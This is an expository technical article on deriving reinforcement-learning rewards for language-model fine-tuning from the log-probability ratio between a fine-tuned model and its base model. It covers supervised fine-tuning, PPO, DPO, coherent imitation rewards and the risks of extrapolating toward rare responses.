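# Reward signals for language model fine-tuning without human preference labels

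## Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the need for a reward

A language model is a neural network that continues text. Developers first train it on a large collection of documents to predict what comes next, which yields a *base model*. They then *fine-tune* it to follow instructions, answer questions or write working code. Fine-tuning comes in two main forms. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply examples of good responses, and training makes those responses more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, each response receives a number called the reward, and training makes those with high rewards more probable.

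Reinforcement learning therefore needs a source for that number. For chat assistants, the source has usually been people. Annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers train a scoring model on these judgements, called *preference labels*. Collecting the labels takes money and months of work, so several research groups have looked for rewards they can compute from existing models. One such reward compares the probabilities that a fine-tuned model and its base model assign to the same response.

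### The probability of a response

Language models work on *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, give the example of "learning", which a model may handle as "learn" followed by "-ing". From a prompt $x$ and the tokens written so far, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. To write a response, a program draws one token from that distribution, appends it, and repeats until it draws a special end token. The probability of a whole response $y = (y_1, \dots, y_T)$ is then the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each one conditional on everything before it:

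$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model and $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens before position $t$. A response of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25 has a probability of 0.1. The product shrinks quickly as responses get longer, and a response of 500 tokens, each with probability one half, has a probability of about $3 \times 10^{-151}$. Researchers therefore work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. In the three-token example, the natural logs are −0.69, −0.22 and −1.39, which sum to −2.30, the log of 0.1.

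Each extra token adds a zero or negative term to a response's log-probability, so long responses tend to have lower log-probabilities than short ones, whatever their quality. When two models score the same response, the log of the ratio of their probabilities is the sum of the differences between their log-probabilities for each token.

In reinforcement learning terms, the model is a *policy*, a rule that gives each possible action a probability. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) defines the state as the text so far and the action as the next token, and the environment only appends that token to the text. This setup has no built-in reward, because a reply to an email doesn't come with a score in the way that a game of Go ends in a win or a loss.

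### Supervised fine-tuning as imitation

A *demonstration* is a prompt paired with a response for the model to imitate. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) starts from the base model, $p$, and adjusts its weights to maximise the average log-probability of the responses in a fixed dataset $D$ of demonstrations:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \sim D}\left[\log \pi(y \mid x)\right]$$

The result is the SFT model, $q$. Because the log-probability of a demonstration is a sum over its tokens, training raises the probability of each $t$-th token given the prompt and the first $t-1$ tokens of the demonstration. Pretraining uses the same computation on different text.

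There is another way to write this objective, and it needs a quantity that comes up constantly in this field. The *KL divergence* (for Kullback and Leibler) between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the average log-ratio between them over samples from $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim P}\left[\log \frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right]$$

The KL divergence is zero only when the two distributions are equal, and swapping them generally changes its value. If $P$ splits its probability 90/10 between two responses and $Q$ splits it 50/50, the divergence is 0.37 with samples from $P$ and 0.51 with samples from $Q$. The author of the demonstrations can also be treated as a policy, called the expert. Maximising the SFT objective is the same as minimising the KL divergence from the expert to the model, because that divergence equals a constant that depends only on the expert, minus the SFT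 objective. SFT is therefore imitation, which roboticists were doing decades earlier and call *behavioural cloning*.

One well-known weakness of imitation on fixed data is overfitting. When demonstrations are few, long training makes those responses more probable but does little, or does harm, on other prompts. Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Rewarding PPO*, make this their main criticism of plain SFT. Overfitting can be hard to diagnose, though, because a model can get worse at predicting an expert's exact words while its answers get better. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, found that their SFT models overfitted after one pass through the data, as measured by the loss on held-out demonstrations, yet people's ratings of the answers kept improving with further passes.

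The other weakness appears once the model writes its own text. During SFT, the model predicts each token from the demonstrator's preceding words, even if it would have chosen a wrong token earlier, as *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes. In use, the model has to continue from its own mistakes, which its training data may not cover. Researchers call this *exposure bias*. It also affects student models that copy a stronger model's token probabilities on fixed texts, as *A Recipe for Long-Context Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes for long documents in particular.

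Researchers disagree somewhat about how bad this gets. Sun and van der Schaar reproduce a classic bound from imitation learning. If a cloned policy errs at a rate $ε$ on the expert's states, its expected number of mistakes over $T$ steps can grow like $T^2 ε$, because one early mistake may leave it in unfamiliar states for all the remaining steps. If the policy instead trains on the states it reaches itself, with an expert supplying the right action in each, the bound grows only like $Tε$. For an error rate of one in a thousand over 100 steps, the first bound is roughly 10 mistakes and the second is roughly 0.1.

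These are worst cases, however, for a measure that counts wrong actions. SFT minimises log loss, and *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (2024) proves a bound on the distance between the learned policy and the expert over entire sequences. The bound shrinks with the number of demonstrations and does not contain $T$ explicitly. This is roughly because the log loss summed over tokens is the log loss of the whole response, so a small value limits how far complete responses can stray. Zeng and colleagues caution that such guarantees assume exact minimisation of the loss, which cannot be achieved in practice for a neural network, and they know of no study of how the resulting errors affect performance. Compounding error is therefore a plausible mechanism in real language models, but the quadratic law is not something to take literally.

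### Training on the model's own responses

Both weaknesses suggest training the model on its own text. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the field by where the responses come from. Training is *off-policy* when they come from another source, such as human experts, a stronger model or an earlier version of the same model, and *on-policy* when the current model has just produced them. SFT is off-policy. The distinction resembles the one between offline and online reinforcement learning, but "online" usually means only that data collection continues during training. For example, a developer who buys new demonstrations every week and fine-tunes on them is still training off-policy.

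Off-policy data can contain behaviour that the model would rarely produce on its own, while on-policy data contains the model's actual mistakes and the awkward partial responses that follow from them. A dataset of demonstrations doesn't include scores for responses the model has just generated, so a reward $r(x,y)$ is needed to score them.

Nearly all the methods in this area use the reward inside the same objective:

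$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, b(\cdot \mid x)\big) \Big]$$

The policy $\pi$ is trained to maximise the expected reward minus β times its KL divergence from a fixed model $b$, the *anchor*, which is usually the SFT model. The divergence is now averaged over responses from $\pi$, so the penalty on a sampled response is β times its log-probability under $\pi$ minus its log-probability under $b$. The penalty becomes large when $\pi$ favours text that is very improbable under the anchor. Without it (β = 0), the best policy would write the top-scoring response to each prompt, which is often strange because most rewards only approximate what people want. Ouyang and colleagues included the penalty for this reason. With a very large β, the policy hardly moves from $b$.

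Nobody can compute these averages exactly, because the number of possible responses is astronomical. Algorithms estimate them from samples, and the usual one is *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO). One round of it goes like this:

1. The current policy writes a response to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward function scores each complete response, and the program subtracts the KL penalty.
3. A second network, the *critic*, predicts from every partial response how much reward is still to come. If its prediction is 0.4 before a token and 0.7 after it, that token did better than expected by 0.3. PPO combines such differences over the later tokens into an *advantage* for each token, and in this way spreads one score at the end over hundreds of small choices.
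4. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for the others, in clipped steps. With the common clipping value of 0.2, the objective offers no further gain once a good token has reached 1.2 times the probability it had at sampling time, or a bad one has fallen to 0.8 times. The critic gets an update as well, to bring its predictions closer to the rewards that came in.

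The updated policy then generates new responses. The clipping matters because the advantages are estimated for the policy that generated the sampled responses, and they become unreliable once training moves the policy far from that one. The critic uses a lot of memory. Zeng and colleagues describe two popular alternatives, RLOO and GRPO, that drop the critic and compare each response with other responses to the same prompt.

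### How preference labels supply the reward

The standard pipeline is the one that Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a fine-tuned version of the company's GPT-3 model. They hired about 40 contractors. The SFT stage used demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. For another dataset of 33,000 prompts the contractors ranked between four and nine model responses each, which yields between 6 and 36 pairs per ranking. A *reward model*, itself a language model with a single number as its output, then learned to reproduce the rankings. Its training assumes that the probability of a person preferring response $y_w$ to response $y_l$ is

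$$\sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

so that a lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and only differences in reward count. Finally PPO trained the SFT model against this reward on 31,000 prompts that carried no human labels. The contractors preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters.

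The pipeline uses comparisons because people find it easier to pick the better of two answers than to write a good one. But individual labels are noisy. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Costs also vary a lot. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a project to train reward models, fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months at 10 to 70 cents per labelled pair, or roughly 100,000 labels for well under 100,000 dollars. In *Lecture 8* of a course on post-training, Lambert puts a typical contract with a data vendor at about half a million dollars, and says much of the first batches is thrown out while buyer and vendor work out what they want. The Skywork team also found that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to their initial set barely improved the reward model.

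However, demonstrations typically cost more to obtain than preference data, according to Zeng and colleagues. Paying for new demonstrations to avoid preference labels could therefore cost more than it saves. The saving comes from reusing demonstrations already needed for SFT.

### What can take the place of preference labels

Four kinds of material turn up in the methods that do without labels:

- Demonstrations can do more than serve as text to copy. *Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour would be optimal. A method named SPIN takes a shorter route and treats each demonstration as the winner over the model's own response to the same prompt.
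- Prompts without answers are cheap and plentiful. They carry no reward, but once a reward exists, on-policy training can use as many of them as the developer can find.
- Reference answers let a program check the result. Zeng and colleagues describe one scheme that gives 2 points for an answer that matches the reference, −1.5 for one that does not and −2 when the program can find no answer, plus or minus a point for format. This suits mathematics, and is no use for a poem.
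- Pairs of checkpoints, meaning saved copies of a model at different stages of training, differ by whatever the training in between changed. Zhang and colleagues use the log of the ratio between the probabilities under $q$ and under $p$ as their reward.

Fine-tuning without preference labels omits only the step in which people compare two responses and record which is better in order to build the reward. It still depends on human data. People wrote most of the text used to train the base model. They also wrote the demonstrations, unless another model did, and human feedback may well have shaped that model. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4 write responses to 9,000 prompts for some of their experiments. They took the prompts for their PPO stage from UltraFeedback, a preference dataset, but did not use its preferences. Reference answers come from whoever set the problems.

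## Deriving a reward from two language models

For any reward, a short formula gives the exact policy that maximises the KL-regularised objective. The formula also works in reverse, from a policy to a reward. A developer who has a base model and its fine-tuned version can therefore compute a reward from the two without further training.

### The best policy for a given reward

For a single prompt $x$, both parts of the objective fit into one average over the policy's own responses:

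$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\left[r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{b(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Suppose for now that $\pi$ can be any distribution over responses, with none of the limits of a real network. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, give a full derivation of the optimum. The key step is to reweight the anchor by the exponential of the reward:

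$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, b(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} b(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{b(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

and putting this expression into the objective cancels the anchor, which leaves

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x) \,\|\, \pi^*(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

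The policy now appears only in the KL divergence, which is never negative and is zero only when $\pi = \pi^*$. So $\pi^*$ is the single best policy, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the highest value any policy can reach on that prompt.

A one-point lead in reward multiplies the odds of one response over another by about 2.7 when β = 1 and by about 22,000 when β = 0.1. A response with zero probability under the anchor stays at zero, however high its reward. Developers can't compute $\pi^*$ for a language model because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible response. They use PPO to approach it instead.

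### From a policy back to a reward

The equation for $r(x,y)$ above is the reverse formula. Anyone who has the anchor and its optimal policy can recover the reward, except for the term $\beta \log Z(x)$, which is the same for every response to a given prompt.

The missing constant doesn't change the optimal policy. If two rewards differ by an amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt, the factor $e^{f(x)/\beta}$ multiplies both the weight of every response and $Z(x)$, so it cancels. Rafailov and colleagues also prove that among all the rewards that differ only in this way, exactly one is a pure log-ratio, the one for which $Z(x) = 1$. The constant does matter for comparing scores across prompts, so a log-ratio of 3 on a cooking question and 1 on a programming question doesn't mean that the cooking answer was better.

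*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, uses this identity to learn from preference labels without a separate reward model. Only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt matters in the preference formula, so the constant cancels when log-ratios replace the rewards. If a person preferred $y_w$ to $y_l$, the loss for that pair is

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{b(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{b(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

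Minimising this loss trains $\pi$ directly, without sampling or PPO. The log-ratio between the trained policy and the anchor is the policy's *implicit reward*, and the policy is already optimal for it. In experiments with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did at least as well as the PPO pipeline at controlling sentiment, summarising and holding a dialogue.

In DPO, people's comparisons determine the log-ratio. Without preference labels, the identity runs the other way. The models come first, with the base model $p$ as the anchor and the SFT model $q$ as the optimal policy, and the reward follows:

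$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

By construction, $q$ is the optimal policy for this reward when the anchor is $p$ and the KL coefficient is β. Scoring a response takes one pass through each model.

### An example with three responses

Suppose that a prompt has only three possible responses, and take β = 1.

| Response | $p$ | $q$ | $q/p$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.51 |
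| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.4 | 2.0 | 0.69 |

The reward measures the change in a response's probability between the two models. The fine-tuned model gives A and B the same probability, but A has the lower reward because fine-tuning made A less likely and didn't change B's probability. A response whose probability rose from one in a million to one in ten thousand would score 4.6, far above C, even though $q$ would almost never generate it.

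Multiplying each $p$ by $e^{r}$ gives 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, which is $q$ again, with $Z(x) = 1$. Training on this reward with $p$ as the anchor and β = 1 would therefore just reproduce the SFT model. Improving on the SFT model requires a different anchor or coefficient.

The average reward is 0.12 for responses sampled from $q$ and −0.12 for responses sampled from $p$. The averages have these signs for any two models that differ. The average under $q$ is the KL divergence from $q$ to $p$, which is positive. The average under the reference model $p$ is minus the divergence in the other direction, as Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) point out in *From r to Q*. The higher average score of the SFT model's responses is therefore not evidence that they are better.

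### A reward for every token

A score for the whole response doesn't show how much each token contributed. The log-ratio is a sum over tokens, and the theory that justifies using each term as a reward comes from robotics. In *Coherent Soft Imitation Learning*, Watson, Huang and Heess (2023) wanted to improve cloned policies with reinforcement learning, but methods that learn a reward from scratch tend to destroy the cloned behaviour early in training, while the reward is still poor. They looked for a reward under which the cloned policy is optimal from the start, a property they call *coherence*.

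Their derivation needs two quantities. The value $V(s)$ of a state is the most that a policy can expect to collect from there on, net of KL penalties. $Q(s,a)$ is the corresponding amount after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The *soft Bellman equation* links them:

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right], \qquad V(s) = \beta \log \sum_{a} p(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\beta}$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The equation is "soft" because $V$ is a smoothed maximum of $Q$ over actions, which approaches the true maximum as β goes to zero. For text, γ is usually 1, and the expectation drops out because the chosen token determines the next state.

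Choosing an action in one state is the same kind of problem as choosing a whole response, with $Q$ in the place of the reward. The optimal policy is therefore $q(a \mid s) = p(a \mid s)\, e^{(Q(s,a) - V(s))/\beta}$. Taking logarithms and substituting the Bellman equation for $Q$ gives

$$\beta \log \frac{q(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[V(s')\right] - V(s)$$

The inversion theorem of Watson and colleagues is this equation solved for $r$. They call the left-hand side the *coherent reward*. It differs from $r$ by two value terms, which are unknown but can safely be ignored. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding $\gamma\, \mathbb{E}[\Phi(s')] - \Phi(s)$ to a reward leaves the optimal policy unchanged for any bounded function $\Phi$ of the state. The two value terms are a case of this *potential-based shaping*, with $V$ as $\Phi$.

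For text, the values of the intermediate states cancel when summed over a whole response, because each appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The value after the final token is zero, so only $-V(s_0)$ remains, where $s_0$ is the prompt. This is the constant from before, since $V(s_0) = \beta \log Z(x)$.

The three responses show how shaping gives reward to tokens before the end of a response. Suppose that A starts with "No", B and C both start with "Yes", and B and C differ in their second token. The probability of "Yes" is 0.5 under $p$ and 0.7 under $q$, so that token gets a reward of 0.336. After "Yes", the probability of B's second token is 0.6 under $p$ and 0.429 under $q$, which gives a reward of −0.336. For C's second token, the probabilities are 0.4 and 0.571, and the reward is 0.357. The totals are 0 for B and 0.693 for C, as in the table. If the whole reward came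 at the end instead, "Yes" would get none. Its reward of 0.336 is the value of the state it leads to, $\log(0.6 \times 1 + 0.4 \times 2)$, which is above zero because the response might continue as C.

Some evidence suggests that token-level log-ratios can locate mistakes. Rafailov and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model with DPO to summarise Reddit posts. They then took a correct summary of a post about a job offer and changed the salary to 250k and the job to a management position. The token rewards changed mainly at the altered words. This is a qualitative result on a handful of summaries, and the log-ratio came from preference training, so it doesn't establish that the log-ratio between an SFT model and its base would also locate mistakes.

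### What the reward looks like away from the demonstrations

Watson and colleagues describe how the coherent reward should behave if cloning goes well, where $D$ is the set of demonstrations:

$$\beta \log \frac{q(a \mid s)}{p(a \mid s)} \;\begin{cases} \geq 0 & \text{if } s \text{ and } a \text{ are in } D \\ < 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is in } D \text{ but } a \text{ is not} \\ = 0 & \text{if } s \text{ is not in } D \end{cases}$$

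In a state that the expert visited, cloning makes the expert's action more likely and the other actions less likely overall. In a state that the expert never visited, the policy has learned nothing, so the two distributions should agree and every action should earn zero reward. A robot that strays off the demonstrated path then earns no reward until it returns, which counteracts the drift of cloned policies.

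All of this requires $q$ to equal $p$ away from the data. In the robot experiments $p$ was a uniform distribution over actions, so $q$ had to become uniform in unfamiliar states. Watson and colleagues found that ordinary neural networks typically drifted to extreme actions in those states instead, which produces large log-ratios that the data don't support. They replaced the final layer with a wide one that uses periodic functions, so that predictions return to a default in states far from the demonstrations. They also kept correcting the reward during training, raising it on expert data and lowering it on the learner's own data.

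With these changes the method worked well on simulated robots:

- On standard walking and running tasks it came close to the best competing method.
- With a 27-dimensional robot hand it matched or beat plain cloning, while methods that learn the policy and the reward against each other were often unstable.
- On some tasks a single demonstration was enough, even though the cloned policy itself was ineffective.
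- With human demonstrations of lifting, placing and inserting objects, it needed up to 200 demonstrations. From camera images it solved only the simpler tasks.

When a policy cloned from plenty of demonstrations could not do a task, reinforcement learning on its log-ratio didn't help. On tasks that end on success, the mostly positive rewards initially encouraged the robot never to finish. Watson and colleagues fixed this by subtracting an upper bound on the reward at every step. This is not potential-based shaping, because the total subtracted grows with the number of steps. A language model also controls when its response ends, so the same problem affects response length.

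In *Coherent Off-Policy Improvement of Large Behavior Models with Learned Rewards*, Scherer, Watson and colleagues (2026) applied the method to pi-0.5, a large pretrained model that controls robots. The success rate reached at least 90% on five of six simulated tasks, including Threading, where it rose from 14% to 92%. It barely improved on the sixth, a long assembly task. On a real robot that had to push a cube along a track, the model performed near-perfectly after 28 minutes of practice, while pi-0.5 trained on the same number of extra demonstration samples succeeded about half the time.

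These results are weaker evidence about large models than the headline suggests, because the reward came from a separate, much smaller policy with the special final layer and a uniform $p$, not from pi-0.5. The robot carried out the average of the two policies' actions. Scherer and colleagues also warn that the method reinforces whatever the demonstrators did badly, such as hesitating.

### Does a fine-tuned language model meet the condition?

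Language models have one advantage over robots here. Fine-tuning starts from $p$, so $q$ equals $p$ everywhere before the first update and doesn't have to relearn a default. After a short run with a small learning rate, $q$ should still be close to $p$ on most text.

But the SFT objective doesn't keep the two models close on text outside the demonstrations. The same weights process every prompt, and the loss doesn't penalize changes on other text. Small differences also add up over a long response. If $q$ gives unrelated text slightly higher probabilities, by 0.05 per token on the log scale, a 500-token response gains 25 points for reasons that may have nothing to do with the demonstrations. A developer could measure this by averaging the log-ratio over such text, but most language models have no built-in mechanism like the periodic layer to keep that average near zero.

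More fundamentally, the condition conflicts with the purpose of fine-tuning. Developers fine-tune on a few thousand prompts because they want the model to change on all the others. If the condition held strictly, every response to a new prompt would get a reward of zero, which would be useless for training. Self-Rewarding PPO (Zhang et al.) scores responses to prompts outside the SFT set, so it works only if $q$ differs from $p$ there.

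A fine-tuned language model therefore almost certainly violates the condition, and useful training on new prompts requires it to. Instead, we have to hope that on unfamiliar prompts the difference between the two models still points towards the qualities of the demonstrations. The inversion theorem and the shaping argument hold regardless, since they apply to any $q$ and $p$, but the three-way sign pattern does not carry over.

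### Supervised fine-tuning as a search for a reward

If the log-ratio is a reward, then SFT has been changing a reward all along. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, make this argument formally. They begin with imitation as a matching problem, in which the policy's distribution over states and actions should be close to the expert's, with a KL penalty for leaving the base model. They measure closeness with an *f-divergence*, a member of a family that includes the KL divergence. A standard duality result turns the matching problem into a search over rewards:

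$$\min_{r}\Big[\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{expert}}\left[f^*(-r)\right] + \max_{\pi}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, p)\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the KL-regularised problem, whose best value is $V(s_0)$. The function $f^*$ depends on the chosen divergence. For the *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability, Wang and colleagues take $f^*(t) = t$. The objective is then to maximise the average reward on the demonstrations minus $V(s_0)$. Writing the reward as a log-ratio plus value terms cancels $V(s_0)$ and leaves the average of $\beta \log \pi - \beta \log p$ over the demonstrations. Since $p$ is fixed, maximising this is ordinary SFT.

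Wang and colleagues assume that the starting model is optimal for some initial reward and that the later value terms are zero. They also use $f^*(t) = t$ without restriction, although for total variation this holds only when $t$ is between −½ and ½. In the three-response example, with β = 1, the rewards of −0.51 and 0.69 fall outside that range.

The conclusion also holds without total variation. Every policy is optimal for the reward given by its log-ratio with the base model. So a search over policies is also a search over rewards, and maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations finds the reward whose optimal policy best predicts them. This shorter argument requires only that the model can represent the policies in question. But the claim is weak, because it amounts to a change of variables and applies equally to SFT on bad demonstrations.

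Wang and colleagues tested a practical suggestion more than the theory itself. They noticed that the KL penalty doesn't affect the gradient in ordinary SFT, since $\log p$ is a constant, and proposed smaller learning rates as a substitute. For Mistral-7B, they lowered the SFT learning rate from $2 \times 10^{-5}$ to $1 \times 10^{-6}$ and then applied DPO. The length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an instruction-following benchmark, rose from 15.6% to 21.5%. For Llama 3 8B, with a smaller cut in the learning rate, it rose from 17.3% to 19.4%. Lower learning rates can help for many reasons, so these gains don't confirm the account of SFT as reward learning.

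They also report a more relevant correlation. SFT checkpoints whose log-ratio agreed better with existing preference judgements on AlpacaEval 2 also tended to perform better. This fits the idea that good demonstrations push the implicit reward in a useful direction, although a general improvement in the model could produce both the better agreement and the better performance.

*UFT* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026) reaches the log-ratio by a rougher argument. It treats each demonstration as a response with the maximum score of 1 and trains the model to move $\sigma(\beta \log(\pi/p))$ toward 1. This also raises the probability of the demonstrations, but the effect weakens once the log-ratio is large. With 20,000 training examples, Mistral 7B's average scores on two sets of benchmarks were 0.2 and 1.1 points higher than with plain SFT. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 0.2 points lower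 on one set and 0.3 higher on the other.

### Any two models give a reward

The algebra holds whatever the quality of either model. Rafailov and colleagues show that any language model is optimal for some reward at the token level, though this reward may not be smooth or well-behaved. If we fine-tune a base model on wrong sums, the log-ratio will reward wrong sums. If we add random noise to a model's weights, the noisy model is optimal for the log-ratio between it and the original. Swapping $q$ and $p$ in the three-response example gives rewards of 0.51, 0 and −0.69, which make the base model the optimal policy.

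The log-ratio recovers what the demonstrators were aiming at only if they behave like the base model with its probabilities reweighted by the exponential of their true reward, and if $q$ copies them accurately. People who write answers from scratch have no particular reason to behave this way. Even when both conditions hold, the result is a shaped version of the true reward. Watson and colleagues note that recovering the unshaped reward would require demonstrations from two different environments or with two different discount factors.

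The log-ratio includes everything that SFT changed. Base models often continue a question with more questions instead of answering it, so part of a high score may only reflect that the response is an answer at all. Matching the demonstrators' usual length, layout and favourite phrases also raises the score, as does whatever makes their answers correct. The formula cannot separate these effects, so a stock opening phrase that appears in every demonstration can add more to the reward than the token that makes the answer correct.

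## What training on the log-ratio reward can add

Reinforcement learning on the log-ratio between the SFT model and its base can either return the SFT model or move the policy well past it, depending on the anchor and the KL coefficient. These settings don't determine whether the move is an improvement, and there is a general argument that this kind of training cannot create information about what a good response is.

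### The optimal policy for each anchor and coefficient

From here on, the reward is the plain log-ratio $\log(q/p)$, as Zhang and colleagues define it, so β is only the weight of the KL penalty. Putting this reward into the formula for the optimal policy gives

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; b(y \mid x) \left(\frac{q(y \mid x)}{p(y \mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With the base model as the anchor ($b = p$) and β = 1, this is just $q$ again, so perfect optimisation adds nothing to SFT. With a larger β the optimum lies between the two models. With a smaller β it lies beyond $q$, because, up to a constant for each prompt,

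$$\log \pi^* = \log q + \left(\tfrac{1}{\beta} - 1\right)(\log q - \log p)$$

This is *extrapolation*: the policy goes past the SFT model in the direction that SFT moved the base model.

If the anchor is the SFT model ($b = q$), the factor in front of $(\log q - \log p)$ is $1/\beta$, so the optimum lies beyond $q$ for every finite β. Anchoring at $q$ with coefficient β has the same optimum as anchoring at $p$ with coefficient $\beta/(1+\beta)$. For example, β = 1 with anchor $q$ matches β = 0.5 with anchor $p$. The anchor can also be a third model, as in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026), which transfers the log-ratio of one pair of models to a different student.

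Without a KL term, the best policy puts all its probability on the response with the highest ratio, however unlikely that response is under $q$.

The table shows the optimum for the three responses from the earlier example, whose ratios are 0.6, 1 and 2. The last column gives the share of a fourth, very rare response, D, if we add it to the set.

| Anchor | β | A | B | C | D, if added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
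| $p$ | 2 | 40% | 31% | 29% | 0.001% |
| $p$ | 1 | 30% | 30% | 40% | 0.01% |
| $q$ | 4 | 25% | 29% | 46% | 0.03% |
| $q$ | 1 | 14% | 23% | 63% | 0.8% |
| $q$ | 0.5 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 33% |
| $q$ | 0.2 | 0.2% | 2.3% | 97.5% | 99.999% |
| either | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

### Rare responses with large ratios

In the earlier example, the probability of response D rose from one in a million under $p$ to one in ten thousand under $q$, a ratio of 100. With anchor $q$ and β = 0.5, D's weight before normalisation is 0.0001 × 100² = 1. The other three weights sum to 2, so D gets a third of the probability. With β = 0.2, D's weight is 0.0001 × 100⁵, or one million, and the others sum to 13, so D gets almost all of the probability.

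D could be an excellent answer that the base model almost never wrote, or garbage to which the two models happen to assign slightly different tiny probabilities. SFT does little to prevent the second case, because moving one ten-thousandth of the probability onto D raises the SFT loss by only about 0.0001 per demonstration.

The ratio at which a rare response becomes dangerous depends heavily on β. If a response has a probability of 0.0001 under $q$, its weight reaches 1 at a ratio of 6.3 when β = 0.2, 100 when β = 0.5, and $10^{16}$ when β = 4.

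Fang, Wang and Pei (2026), in *D²-OPD*, prove a general version of this for single tokens. They show that a reward can be accurate on average under the SFT model (their "teacher") and still shift the optimal policy toward tokens that this model rarely predicts. Suppose the reward is 4.3 points too high on a group of tokens with a combined probability of 0.0001, and almost exactly right everywhere else. Its root-mean-square error under $q$ is only 0.04, but at β = 0.5 the optimal policy gives those tokens a third of the probability. A developer who checked the reward on typical outputs of the SFT model would probably not notice the problem.

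Their remedy is a hard limit on the KL divergence from the new policy to $q$ at each token. If the limit is $\epsilon$ and a group of tokens has probability $\rho$ under $q$, the new policy can give the group at most

$$\frac{\epsilon + \log 2}{\log(1/\rho)}$$

With a limit of 1, the bound is 18% for a group of tokens with probability 0.0001 and 12% for one with probability 0.000001, so it shrinks only slowly as tokens get rarer.

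This problem appeared before the log-ratio was used in reinforcement learning. *Contrastive Decoding* (2022) generates text by choosing tokens with a high log-ratio between a strong and a weak language model. The log-ratio alone sometimes favoured highly implausible tokens, so the method considers only tokens whose probability under the strong model is at least a set fraction of the top token's probability. *REOPD* (2026) warns that multiplying the log-ratio by the same factor everywhere can amplify its extreme peaks.

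Long responses make the optimum even more extreme, because small differences per token add up. At β = 0.5, an average difference of 0.02 per token over 500 tokens multiplies the odds between two responses by about 490 million. The exact optimum for a real language model may therefore put most of its probability on a few strange responses, even at moderate values of β.

### Why real runs stop well short of the optimum

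Trained models don't usually behave like the bottom rows of the table, partly because training cannot reinforce a response the policy never samples. Zhang and colleagues made two or three passes over their prompts, so a policy close to $q$ would have only a two or three in ten thousand chance of writing D for a given prompt during the whole run. *The Invisible Leash* (2025) makes the same point about correct answers to hard problems. If training draws $n$ samples, they rarely include an answer whose probability is far below $1/n$.

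Seeing a rare response once isn't enough either. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) proves that if only a rare event earns reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of the gradient from one sample is at most the square root of the event's probability. For D, this limit is 0.01, so the gradient must be averaged over around 10,000 samples before the signal matches the noise. The log-ratio also rewards other responses, so the bound applies only loosely here.

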